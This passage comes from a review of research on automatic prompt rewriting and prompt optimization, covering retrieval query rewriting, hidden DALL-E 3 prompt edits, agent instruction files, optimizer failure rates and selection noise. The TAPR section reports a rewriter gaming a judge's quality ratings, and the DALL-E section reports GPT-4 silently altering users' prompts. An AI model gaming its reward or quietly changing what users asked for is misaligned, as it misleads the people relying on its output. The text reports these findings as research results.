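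Rewriting still lowered the score when Kotte changed the rewriter. On FiQA with one retriever, GPT-4o-mini lowered it by 7.7%. Ministral lowered it by 8.0% with its random variation turned off, compared with 10.3% in the main run. Kotte did not repeat these checks on the other two collections. The share of FiQA queries that got worse also depended on the instruction. It was 23.6% with an instruction to keep all technical terms, names and numbers, 35.3% with the standard instruction, and 42.4% with an invitation to expand and clarify freely.

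### Why a gate did not help

A program could try to predict which rewrites will do harm and block them. Kotte trained a simple statistical model to do this from three features: the change in word overlap, the share of new words and the change in length. The overlap feature gave the model an unfair advantage, because calculating it requires knowing which documents are relevant, and a live search system does not know this.

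Even so, the gate's AUC on FiQA was 0.593. AUC is the probability that the gate rates a randomly chosen harmful rewrite as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. At the chosen threshold, the gate caught 86.5% of the harmful rewrites, but only 38.9% of the rewrites it flagged were harmful, compared with 35.3% of all rewrites, so a flag carried very little information. These figures imply that the gate blocked almost four in five rewrites, which explains why its FiQA score is nearly the same as the score for never rewriting.

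| nDCG@10, one retriever | Never rewrite | Always rewrite | Use the gate | Rewrite only on TREC-COVID | Perfect choice for every query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA | 0.500 | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.530 |
| SciFact | 0.656 | 0.655 | 0.653 | 0.656 | 0.689 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.513 | 0.559 | 0.537 | 0.559 | 0.594 |
| Mean | 0.556 | 0.554 | 0.563 | 0.572 | 0.604 |

The gate clearly beat always rewriting on FiQA, but none of its differences from never rewriting were statistically significant. A perfect gate would have gained only 3 points on FiQA. Deciding once for each collection did better on average than deciding query by query, although Kotte picked TREC-COVID after seeing the results. A team could make the same choice without hindsight by first testing rewriting on a sample of its own queries.

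### Training or filtering the rewriter

Another approach is to train the rewriter on the effects of its own rewrites. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Putting People in LLMs' Shoes*, had Llama 3 8B write up to 100 versions of each training question and answer every version. They used automatic criteria to compare each answer with the answer to the original question, then trained the rewriter to prefer the versions that had led to better answers. After this training on scored answers, the rewriter can rewrite new questions without a score.

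They tested it on medical questions, questions that check truthfulness and general requests to an assistant, with six target models, for 18 combinations. Before training, the rewriter had only an instruction to make the question "more understandable", and it lowered the main score in nine of the 18. After training, its rewrites scored higher than the original questions in all 18. Three of those gains were 0.001 or less, but some were large. With GPT-4o, the main medical score, which measures how many of the necessary facts the answer contains, rose from 0.517 to 0.625 on a test set of 50 questions. The training had used only Llama's answers, so what the rewriter learned carried over to other models.

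A more cautious design limits how much a rewrite can change the original. In *Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Bootstrapping LLMs on Downstream Tasks*, Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2025) rewrote German sentences before an older model, Alpaca, translated them into English. They had a language model translate the English reference translations back into German, then trained a small rewriter to turn the original German into the back-translated version. A filter measures how similar each rewrite is to the original and uses the original if the two differ too much.

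Translation quality, measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, rose by 2.9 points on medical texts, 2.7 on legal texts, 0.3 on computing texts and 0.1 on the Koran. The gains the paper reports on classification tasks are harder to trust. For sentiment analysis, the researchers told the rewriter to strengthen the positive tone of positive sentences and the negative tone of negative ones, an instruction that depends on the answer the target model is supposed to find.

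A similarity filter is a sensible safeguard against invented content, but it weights every word equally. The rewrite dropped five of the ten words in the Roth IRA query, and Kotte attributes the damage to the loss of only one, "transfer".

### Silent rewriting of image prompts

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a large experiment in which prompts were rewritten without users seeing the changes. By default, OpenAI's interface for the image generator DALL-E 3 first had GPT-4 rewrite each prompt, usually by adding detail.

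The researchers registered their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand and ran the experiment in December 2023. Each participant received one of 15 target images and had 25 minutes to reproduce it as closely as possible, using at least ten prompts. Participants earned $4, and the best fifth earned another $8. The researchers randomly assigned people to the older DALL-E 2, to DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts as usual, or to DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to GPT-4 to leave the prompts alone. After exclusions, 1,893 participants remained. For each prompt, the researchers generated ten images and averaged their similarity to the target, measured with the neural network CLIP.

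Without rewriting, DALL-E 3 users beat DALL-E 2 users by 0.0164 on this measure, about a fifth of a standard deviation. With rewriting, the lead was only 0.0069. GPT-4's edits therefore erased 58% of the benefit of the better model (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The true loss may be larger, because the hidden message reduced rewriting but did not eliminate it.

Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. This probably did more harm in their study than in ordinary use. GPT-4 edited the prompts to produce generally better images, and someone who types "a cat on a sofa" may welcome some extra detail. But the participants were trying to reproduce a specific picture, so detail that wasn't in the picture made the copy worse.

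They were also adjusting their prompts. When the researchers ran prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, they got only about half of the total improvement. The rest came from people adapting their prompts to the new model, largely by writing longer descriptions and refining them from one attempt to the next. A hidden rewriter makes this harder because the user sees the image but not the prompt that produced it.

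### Instruction files for coding agents

Coding agents are programs in which a language model reads, edits and tests code largely by itself. Many software projects now contain a file of standing instructions for these agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which becomes part of the agent's prompt on every task. Developers can write the file themselves or run a command that has the agent read the project and write one.

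Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, compared the two with having no file. They used four pairings of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. The agents worked on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of problems from popular Python projects. None of those projects had an instruction file from its developers, so the researchers also built CTXBench, a set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects that did. A task counted as solved if the agent's change passed all the tests.

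| Comparison | Average change in success rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written file against none, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 0.87 |
| Machine-written file against none, CTXBench | −2% | 0.37 |
| Developers' file against none, CTXBench | +2.4% | 0.21 |

Any of these changes could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the direct comparison on CTXBench, where the developers' files beat the machine-written ones (p = 0.038). The machine-written files also raised the cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, increases that were not due to chance. Each agent attempted each task only once, and all the projects were in Python, a language that models handle well.

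The agents acted on the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. Almost every file written by three of the four models contained an overview of the project, but agents with an overview took about as many steps to reach the relevant code as agents without one, and GPT-5.1 mini took more.

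Having a stronger model write the file did not reliably help. When GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder used files written by GPT-5.2 or Sonnet 4.5 instead of their own, success rose by 2% on SWE-bench Lite and fell by 3% on CTXBench.

A plausible explanation is that an agent writing such a file can include only what it finds in the project, which the next agent can also find. A developer can add what the code doesn't show, such as why a fraud report goes to the account team. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out machine-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to necessary instructions missing from the project's documentation.

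### Vague drafts and tuned prompts

Prompts that leave out a lot should gain the most from an unscored rewrite. The results in *TAPR* (Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues, 2026) give some idea of how far this holds. Two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, rewrote very short prompts for a larger target model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after being trained by reinforcement learning. The first three rows of the table give the percentage of correct answers, and the last two give a score out of 5 from GPT-4o-mini.

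| Task and original prompt | Original | Phi, untrained | Llama, untrained | Phi, trained | Llama, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge: "Answer the question" | 56.3 | 48.8 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Questions on a given text: "Answer the question based on the context" | 53.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| School maths: "SOLUTION" | 82.4 | 11.9 | 74.8 | 83.6 | 82.8 |
| News summaries: "Summarize the text" | 3.37 | 3.77 | 3.79 | 3.78 | 3.44 |
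| Summaries of research papers: "Summarize the text" | 3.18 | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.71 | 3.11 |

Every rewrite by an untrained model improved results for the prompt "Summarize the text". That prompt names the task but leaves out length, style and readers, which a rewriter can fill in with ordinary good practice. "SOLUTION" is just as vague, but it doesn't indicate that the task is arithmetic. The untrained Phi model rewrote it as a request for a Python function that adds up even numbers, and accuracy fell to 11.9% when that one prompt was used for all 1,000 test problems. EvoPrompt had the same problem when it started from prompts that did not describe the task.

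Training fixed the worst of this but did not always improve the results. The trained Llama rewriter did worse on summaries than it had before training, and on research papers its prompt scored below the original. One training run of the Phi model ended with a prompt that asked for a "light-hearted, family-friendly joke", and the target model told jokes instead of summarizing the news. Part of the training reward was a judge's rating of the prompt's quality, and Savolainen and colleagues suspect that much of the increase in reward came from higher ratings rather than better answers.

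Rewriting a prompt that already works well can improve it less and harm it more, because few errors are left to fix. The finance queries and the image prompts fit this pattern, since the original wording already suited the retriever or the user's goal. However, none of these experiments tested an improver on a long prompt that a team had tuned for months, so the evidence for that case is indirect.

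The companies' guidance partly supports this. Anthropic recommends its improver when current outputs "need significant improvement", and OpenAI's published instructions told the rewriter to improve an existing prompt "only if it's simple". But Google Cloud also recommends its optimizer for moving existing prompts to a newer model, and those prompts are the most likely to contain a rule like rule 2.

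## How often optimized prompts score below the original

In recent experiments, the share of optimized prompts that scored below the original ranged from one in six to three in five. Much of that variation comes from the tasks and original prompts the researchers chose. An optimizer should still produce a worse prompt less often than a rewriter that never tests anything, because it scores its prompts before returning one.

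### Six optimizers on four tasks

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how often optimized prompts score below the original. They gave six optimizers the same budget of about 100 candidate prompts, with 20 questions for training and another 100 for testing. Five follow published methods: APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt, PromptBreeder and a DSPy-style search. They developed the sixth, PROSE, themselves. Each optimizer ran three times on each of four tasks, for a total of 72 runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 72 on Amazon's Nova Lite. The baseline was the zero-shot score, which the target model gets from an unoptimized prompt without examples.

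In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, 49% of the runs on Haiku scored below zero-shot. This figure appears to cover all four tasks. The first version's results section and the revised version's abstract both give it for four, although the first version's conclusion gives it for only three. The arithmetic also fits four tasks, since 35 of 72 runs is 49%, while no whole number out of the 54 runs on three tasks rounds to 49%.

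If the new prompts were exactly as good as the old ones, chance alone would make half of them score lower. A rate of one half therefore shows only that optimization had no dependable effect on most tasks, not that it damaged half of the prompts.

The Nova Lite results show the size of the losses more clearly. WildBench consists of difficult requests from real users, and XSum asks for very short summaries of news articles. Feedback Bench and HelpSteer2 come from research on models that rate other models' answers. The first row of the table gives the zero-shot scores. The other rows give each optimizer's change from those scores in points, with losses in bold.

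| | Feedback Bench | HelpSteer2 | WildBench | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot score | 80.4 | 70.7 | 64.6 | 73.5 |
| APE | +0.7 | **−1.3** | **−0.2** | +0.4 |
| OPRO | +1.5 | **−0.7** | **−0.4** | 0.0 |
| EvoPrompt | +0.6 | **−1.0** | **−1.7** | **−1.7** |
| PromptBreeder | **−0.2** | +2.1 | +1.0 | **−0.6** |
| DSPy-style | +0.6 | **−1.6** | **−4.4** | **−0.2** |
| PROSE | 0.0 | **−0.7** | 0.0 | **−0.7** |

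Of the 24 averages, 14 are below the zero-shot score and three are equal to it. Eight of the 14 losses are smaller than one point, and across the table optimization lowered the score by about a third of a point on average. The only large loss was 4.4 points, from the DSPy-style search on WildBench.

PROSE shows that these losses are hard to avoid even when an optimizer favors robust prompts. A candidate's average score made up 70% of its rating, and the rest rewarded consistency and penalized poor worst-case results. But Zhang and colleagues found no measurable gain in robustness, and PROSE did not beat zero-shot on any task with Nova Lite.

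### The exception and the headroom test

On HelpSteer2, all six optimizers improved on Haiku's zero-shot score of 68.0, and the best reached 74.8. If none of the 18 HelpSteer2 runs fell below zero-shot, then 35 of the 54 runs (65%) on the other tasks did.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the task rewarding a form of output that Haiku could produce but did not produce by default. In the ticket shop, suppose the staff who check the model's draft replies to refund requests prefer to see the amount and date in the first line. If the model can easily write this way but usually opens with an apology, adding one instruction will raise the score. The same instruction will not help if the model already puts the amount and date first.

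They derived a headroom test from this, which takes about ten minutes and is supposed to predict whether optimization is worthwhile. Before running a search, a developer checks whether the task has a useful output structure that the model can produce but doesn't. The shop could do something similar by writing two or three very different prompts by hand and running them on the same tickets. If none changes the score much, a long search through similar prompts probably won't either.

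The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. Only one task in four showed the effect, and on Nova Lite, prompts from five of the six optimizers scored below zero-shot on that task. A quick test can also miss moderate gains. In a test of 20 tickets, each ticket counts for five percentage points, so an improvement the size of HelpSteer2's would amount to one or two tickets.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, approach the same question through variance. They separate the variation in scores into a part that comes from differences between prompts and a part that comes from randomness in the model's responses. For a score $s$ and a prompt $p$, the standard decomposition is

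$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathrm{Var}_p\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid p]\big) + \mathbb{E}_p\big[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid p)\big]$$

The first term measures how much the prompts differ in quality, and the second measures how much the score varies when the prompt stays the same. If the first is much smaller than the second, an optimizer is mostly selecting prompts by chance.

### 630 runs from a five-word prompt

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, provide a much larger count. They ran six optimizers on seven tasks with five target models, three times each. Each optimizer received a description of the task, started from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and could test prompts on at most 250 inputs per run. Two of the optimizers have not come up before. GrIPS edits a prompt's wording directly, and aPSF divides a prompt into components and updates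 one at a time. BudgetAPO is the researchers' own method.

Some runs returned the original prompt, so the table shows separately how often an optimizer changed the prompt and how often the change was harmful. A change is harmful here if the new prompt scored more than one point below the original.

| Optimizer | New prompts in 105 runs | Share that did harm | Average score, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
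| None (original prompt) | – | – | 58.98 |
| BudgetAPO | 91 | 13% | 63.52 |
| OPRO | 80 | 15% | 61.54 |
| aPSF | 105 | 30% | 61.15 |
| MIPROv2 | 105 | 27% | 61.03 |
| GEPA | 15 | 7% | 59.93 |
| GrIPS | 88 | 22% | 59.78 |

Across all methods, about 21% of the 484 new prompts were harmful by this definition, but every method raised the average score. aPSF produced harmful prompts most often, yet its average gain was larger than that of GrIPS.

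GEPA changed the prompt in only 15 of 105 runs, which makes its 7% less impressive. On five of the seven tasks, its first validation pass needs 300 examples, more than the whole budget of 250. With 1,000 calls on Gemma 4 31B, GEPA matched BudgetAPO. The smaller budget therefore favoured BudgetAPO, which Liu and colleagues designed for it.

Six optimizers on seven tasks give 42 scores, each averaged over the five target models. Thirteen are below the original prompt's score, and all 13 are on four tasks: Python programming, graduate-level knowledge and two tests of following instructions. The worst case was aPSF on programming with GPT-OSS-20B, where the average fell from 72.0 to 61.1, though the three runs differed widely. On HotpotQA, all six optimizers did better than the original prompt, and BudgetAPO raised Gemma's score from 50.6 to 74.3.

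The scorer may explain part of this. On HotpotQA, it takes the text after the last "Answer:" label, or the last line of the reply if there is no label, and measures its word overlap with the correct answer. A model told only to be helpful may well end with a long sentence and lose points for the extra words. A new prompt can raise the score by asking for a short labelled answer, without improving the reasoning. This would be the same kind of headroom that Zhang and colleagues describe.

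Some of the smaller losses are probably noise. The test sets had 150 or 200 items, so one percentage point is two questions at most. Liu and colleagues also compared each result with a single run of the original prompt.

### Gains that shrink on new items

Zhang's and Liu's counts show how often the final score falls, but not whether there was reason to expect a gain. Mitra and Mahmud recorded both validation and test scores, and test accuracy rose in seven of their nine combinations of task and target model.

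They optimized prompts for the six exam subjects separately, which gives 17 new prompts in all. On average, the new prompts gained 7.9 percentage points on the validation set and 5.2 on the test set, so about two thirds of the gain carried over to new items. The share was lower outside the exam questions, where the average gain fell from 15.0 points on validation to 8.9 on test.

Four of the 17 prompts scored below the original on the test set, although three of them had gained on validation. Each of the four lost by one item, which is no more than the change Mitra and Mahmud saw when they reran an unchanged prompt. A team that looked only at overall accuracy could reasonably dismiss these losses as noise.

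Many answers can switch between right and wrong even when the overall loss is this small, as happened on the hearsay task with GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the prompt for that task over its three rounds. The first three rows after the original compare each round with the one before it, and the last row compares the final prompt with the original.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Recoveries | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
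| Original, validation | 68% | – | – |
| Round 1, validation | 44% | 1 | 7 |
| Round 2, validation | 72% | 7 | 0 |
| Round 3, validation | 80% | 2 | 0 |
| Round 3 against the original, test | 71.4% → 69.4% | 8 | 9 |

The first rewrite sharply lowered validation accuracy. The second recovered most of the loss, after the rewriter had seen which validation items the first had turned from right to wrong. By the third round, validation accuracy was up 12 points, which was only three of the 25 items, and the gain did not carry over to the 49 test items. With GPT-4.1 Mini, validation accuracy on the same task rose 20 points, but on the test set seven items went from wrong to right and six from right to wrong.

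Mitra and Mahmud also tested whether it helps to tell the rewriter which items its last edit fixed and broke. They continued from the first-round hearsay prompt ten times, five with this report and five without. An average of 3.1 training items per round changed between right and wrong with the report, compared with 5.2 without it. The net gain in correct training items was almost the same, at 0.3 per round with the report and 0.2 without it.

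Accuracy on the test set fell by an average of 5.3 points with the report and 5.7 without it. The report seems to have made the edits less disruptive, but not better. The experiment covers one task and one target model, and the version with the report also had some extra instructions, so even the difference in churn is only suggestive.

### Experts and worked examples as the competition

"You are a helpful assistant." is a weak baseline for a team that already has a good prompt. Sánchez-Torrón, Akselrod and Rauchwerk (2026), who work at the translation company Smartling, used a stronger one in *To Write or to Automate Linguistic Prompts, That Is the Question*. They compared prompts by the company's experts with minimal DSPy prompts, both before and after GEPA optimized the DSPy prompts. The tasks were translation, inserting a client's preferred terms into an existing translation, and finding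 and classifying translation errors.

For the first two tasks, most differences between expert and optimized prompts were not statistically significant, though optimized prompts inserted the required terms significantly more often in some configurations. In translation, the clearest result favored the expert prompt, which scored 60.75 BLEU with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 58.53 for the optimized prompt.

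Experts did best at detecting errors when a single prompt handled the whole task. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged translations that contain an error with the share of faulty translations that the model flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Target model | Expert | Unoptimized | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
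| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The expert prompt's lead over GEPA was significant for GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini and Qwen. With GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen, GEPA also scored below its unoptimized starting prompt. But with GPT-5.4-mini, it raised the error classification score from 0.33 to 0.49. GEPA was maximizing a mixture of detection and classification, so a gain in one could offset a loss in the other. When the researchers split the task into two prompts and gave detection its own metric, GEPA significantly beat the expert prompts at detection on four of the five models. The two-prompt systems were still generally worse than a single expert prompt.

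The comparison was slightly uneven. GEPA had labelled examples to learn from, while the experts relied mainly on their knowledge of the field. GEPA also ran in its lightest mode, with fewer candidates than usual. A team with a well-tuned prompt would give GEPA that prompt to improve, but the researchers did not try this with the expert prompts. They suggest it as a next step.

Labelled examples may be more useful in the prompt itself than as data for optimizing it. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* compared the two approaches on six tasks with 200 test questions each. GPT-4o-mini averaged 74.5% with a plain instruction. An optimizer modelled on PE2, which revises a prompt based on its errors, averaged 74.1% with 100 labelled examples, 74.3% with 200 and 74.0% with 300. Of its 18 results, 11 were below the plain instruction, one was equal and six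 were above.

Putting 200 of the examples directly in the prompt gave 77.8%. Retrieving the five most similar examples for each question, from a pool of 300, gave 78.3%. These leads are small, and the significance tests compared only the top two results on each task and showed no significant differences. Still, the results suggest that a team with a few hundred labelled tickets should try showing some of them to the model before it runs a search over instructions.

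### Whether gains shrink as models grow

Prompt optimization may help more capable models less. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization as the Scale of LLMs*, tested this with the Qwen 2.5 family. On SST-5, a benchmark for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, EvoPrompt produced a relative improvement in accuracy of 12% for the version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 5.9% for the one with 72 billion. For DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion, the relative improvement was 1.1%, from 56.0% to 56.6%.

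They think the smaller models benefit from hints that larger ones don't need, such as that a text is a news article. For the large models, optimization mostly replaced words in the prompts with synonyms.

Three optimizers were each tested with DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four tasks, giving 24 results. Only four were below the starting score, but most of the gains were tiny. Gemini's starting score on SST-5 varied from 55.6% to 57.6% between optimizers, a difference larger than any of the gains there. DeepSeek is also from a different model family than Qwen, so its results may reflect differences in training as well as size.

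Liu and colleagues' results do not show the same trend. BudgetAPO added 3.8 points for their smallest model (8 billion parameters), 6.4 for one with 20 billion and 3.3 for their largest (120 billion). Their five models all came from different families, though, which makes a trend harder to see. In Mitra and Mahmud's study, the newer GPT-4.1 Mini gained 23.8 points on following checkable instructions, while GPT-4o-mini gained 4.8 from a similar starting score. The stronger model probably made better use of the longer instructions.

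Two recent studies suggest that the effect of optimization depends on how much a model can still improve on the task. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports no gains from four families of optimizer on five outside benchmarks with strong reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It also reports that three of five runs without safeguards ended with degraded prompts. When a model already does a task about as well as it can, optimization may help little and could make results worse.

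*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) covers 141 optimization runs on 559 puzzles. GEPA raised the average accuracy of six of the eight models, but some other combinations of model and optimizer scored below the baseline.

### Why the failure rates differ

The studies count different things, so their failure rates are not directly comparable.

| Study | Target models | Original prompt | What counts as one result | Share below the original |
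|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* | GPT-4o-mini | Plain task instruction | One run | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nova Lite | Zero-shot | Average of three runs | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Zero-shot | One run | 35 of 72 (49%) |
| Mitra and Mahmud | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 Mini | Short, in five sections | One new prompt | 4 of 17 (24%) |
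| Liu and colleagues | Five models, 8 to 120 billion parameters | "You are a helpful assistant." | One new prompt, if more than a point lower | About 21% of 484 |
| Zhou, Wu and colleagues | DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash | One-sentence instruction | One before-and-after comparison | 4 of 24 (17%) |

Liu and colleagues do not count losses of up to one point as failures, a rule that would remove more than half of the Nova Lite failures. They also use the weakest original prompt as their baseline, whereas the two studies with the highest failure rates compare optimized prompts with instructions that already suited the model fairly well.

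Small training sets are another likely cause. With 20 questions and about 100 candidates, Zhang and colleagues' optimizers could easily have picked a prompt that scored well by chance. But more data does not always help, since the PE2-style optimizer did no better with 300 examples than with 100. Most of the target models are also small or mid-tier, and many are no longer current, so the rates may not hold for the models teams use now.

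Large gains are as well documented as the failures. Mitra and Mahmud's best privacy prompt raised accuracy from 44.7% to 71.1% with no regressions. GEPA and the simpler DCPS also made large gains on several of the tasks described earlier. Because results vary so much, their average does not reliably predict how any one prompt will perform.

The results against strong baselines are the most relevant to the ticket prompt, which already states the task, the rules and the output format, so an optimizer can't improve it simply by adding them. The failure rate might well be higher than the 21% for prompts that started from five words, but neither these studies nor the experiments on unscored rewriting included a long prompt that a team had already tuned.

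## Why small samples select the wrong prompt

On a small validation set, luck can decide which prompt scores highest. Suppose a prompt sorts 70% of all the shop's tickets correctly. On 20 randomly chosen tickets it should get about 14 right, but 12 or 16 would be unremarkable. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{20}} \approx 0.1025$$

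or about 10 percentage points. Twenty is a realistic number, since the optimizers in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* had only 20 training questions.

### The best of ten equally good prompts

Now suppose the rewriter produces ten prompts that all have a true accuracy of 70%. Some will do better than others on the 20 tickets, and the optimizer picks the highest score. If the errors are independent, the expected highest score among $K$ prompts is roughly

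$$p + \kappa_K\,\sigma$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws it is about 1.54, which gives 0.70 + 1.54 × 0.1025 ≈ 0.86. (An exact calculation in whole tickets gives 85%.) The winner seems to be 16 points better than it is.

In practice the figure is lower because all ten prompts run on the same tickets. A sample with several hard tickets lowers all ten scores, and this shared variation cannot put one prompt ahead of another. If it accounts for half of the variance in scores, the expected best score is about 81%.

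A slightly worse prompt can win in the same way. Suppose the original prompt has a true accuracy of 75% and each of the ten rewrites has 70%. If their errors are independent, at least one rewrite has about a 75% chance of beating the original on 20 tickets. The shop would then switch prompts and lose five points of accuracy. The winner's score falls back to about 70% on new tickets because the luck that made it win does not carry over. This effect, called the winner's curse, probably explains part of why the gains Mitra and Mahmud saw shrank from validation to test.

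Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how much of a winner's lead is real. Let $s$ be the spread of the candidates' true accuracies and $e$ the noise that is specific to each candidate. The expected real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

$$h = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

If $s$ is 3 points and $e$ is 7, the share is 16%, so a measured lead of ten points suggests a true lead of about 1.6 points. In Hu and Tang's data, the actual share with 16 validation items ranged from 1% to 51%.

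They also ran a preregistered experiment in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current prompt. The final validation score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 new items when there were 16 validation items, and 1 to 5 points above it when there were 256. One of the tasks, sorting bank customers' queries, is much like the ticket shop's. On that task, with 16 validation items, the validation score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on new queries fell by 0.6 points.

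GEPA's validation scores were misleading too. The table shows GEPA's average gains, in points, with 16 validation items and Qwen3.5-4B, a current small model, as the target.

| Task | Starting prompt | Gain on validation | Gain on 600 new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | Basic | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Sorting bank queries | Basic | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School maths | Basic | 6.2 | −0.9 |
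| Sorting questions by type | GEPA's own best | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Sorting bank queries | GEPA's own best | 25.0 | 4.1 |

The last two rows are closest to the situation of a team that already has a good prompt. Agrawal and colleagues measured GEPA's published gains on separate test sets, so this table is no reason to doubt them.

### When the noise costs accuracy

An inflated score does not always mean a worse prompt. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines 12 optimization runs on detecting toxic text in several languages. The optimizer seemed to have passed over a prompt that was, on average, 2.1 points better than the one it returned. This difference disappeared after a correction for the luck involved in picking out the better prompt. The candidates were practically equal, so the choice between them did not matter.

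The noise does more damage when most candidates are worse than the current prompt. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on new items, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were improvements. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) tested a program that accepts any edit that raises the score on the same 40 problems. When no real improvement was available, it accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them failed to raise accuracy on 120 new problems. The smallest model ended 4.9 points worse. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their exploratory runs but not in their preregistered ones, so the finding that useless edits are accepted is more dependable than the finding that they cause lasting damage.

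A team can estimate how large a gain chance alone would produce. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) took the score difference between the selected prompt and the original on each validation item and subtracted the average difference. They then flipped the signs at random to simulate as many candidates as the optimizer had tried, and recorded the best result. For SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a document of instructions, 20 candidates on 50 maths problems typically gave a chance gain of 6.2 points. SkillOpt's actual gain was 6.0 points, of which only 0.4 remained on new problems. GEPA also gained 6.0 points on maths, but it tried only three candidates on 100 problems, where chance typically gave 1.9 points. About 4.4 points of GEPA's gain remained on new problems.

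### Rules written for a few examples

Selection noise would exist even if the rewriter were given no tickets. Overfitted text is a different problem, in which the rewriter turns the failures in its input into general rules. If it is given three missorted refund requests that all mention lamps, it might add "Tickets about lamps are refunds." A larger validation set makes the optimizer less likely to select this prompt, but does not stop the rewriter from writing it.

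Gao and colleagues found text of this kind in a prompt that GEPA wrote for competition mathematics. It contained a long passage about fixed-length line segments between the two axes, which is useful for very few other problems. The prompt scored 46.87% on the next year's competition, slightly below the 47.03% without it.

Selecting a prompt on the same examples the rewriter learned from removes the main protection against overfitting. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026), GEPA had no separate validation data and selected its edits this way. On a telecom task, its prompt scored 17.5 on the test set, while the original scored 19.2.

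But hiding failures from the rewriter is probably the wrong response. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared nine ways of informing the rewriter on five datasets. Showing only failures gave the largest average test gain, 8.0 points, compared with 1.4 for showing no examples. This also tied for the best average rank on the gap between tuning and test scores. How the rewriter uses the failures may matter more. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) instructs the rewriter to look for patterns across several failures and never to copy test inputs or answers into the prompt.

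*Optimizing GEPA for production* (Wang, 2026) reports that when Decagon, a company that makes customer-service agents, gave GEPA 500 examples instead of 50, the prompt for a classifier became 75% longer and performed 2% worse. Wang's explanation is that the larger set had more unusual cases and GEPA wrote a rule for each. Decagon now limits prompts to 1,500 characters, which cut them to about a quarter of their previous length.

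This is one company's account of one task, without error estimates, and a 2% difference could be noise. The prompt was 16% shorter with 100 examples than with 50, so length did not grow steadily with data. The length limit also lowered performance by 0.8%. That loss may be acceptable for a faster system, but it does not support Wang's claim that shorter prompts generalize better.

### Why more varied examples may not help

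On a mixed dataset, enlarging a small sample can make good prompts harder to recognize. Suppose one prompt sorts 90% of refund tickets and 60% of delivery tickets correctly, and another does the reverse. On refund tickets alone, the first prompt scores 30 points higher. On an even mixture both score 75%, so their overall scores won't distinguish them, however many tickets are tested.

Gao and colleagues apply their split of the variance to this problem. For $N$ prompts, each with $M$ responses to each of $K$ questions, the expected variance of the measured scores is

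$$\frac{N-1}{N^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_{nk}(1-p_{nk})}{KM} \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(p_n-\bar p)^2$$

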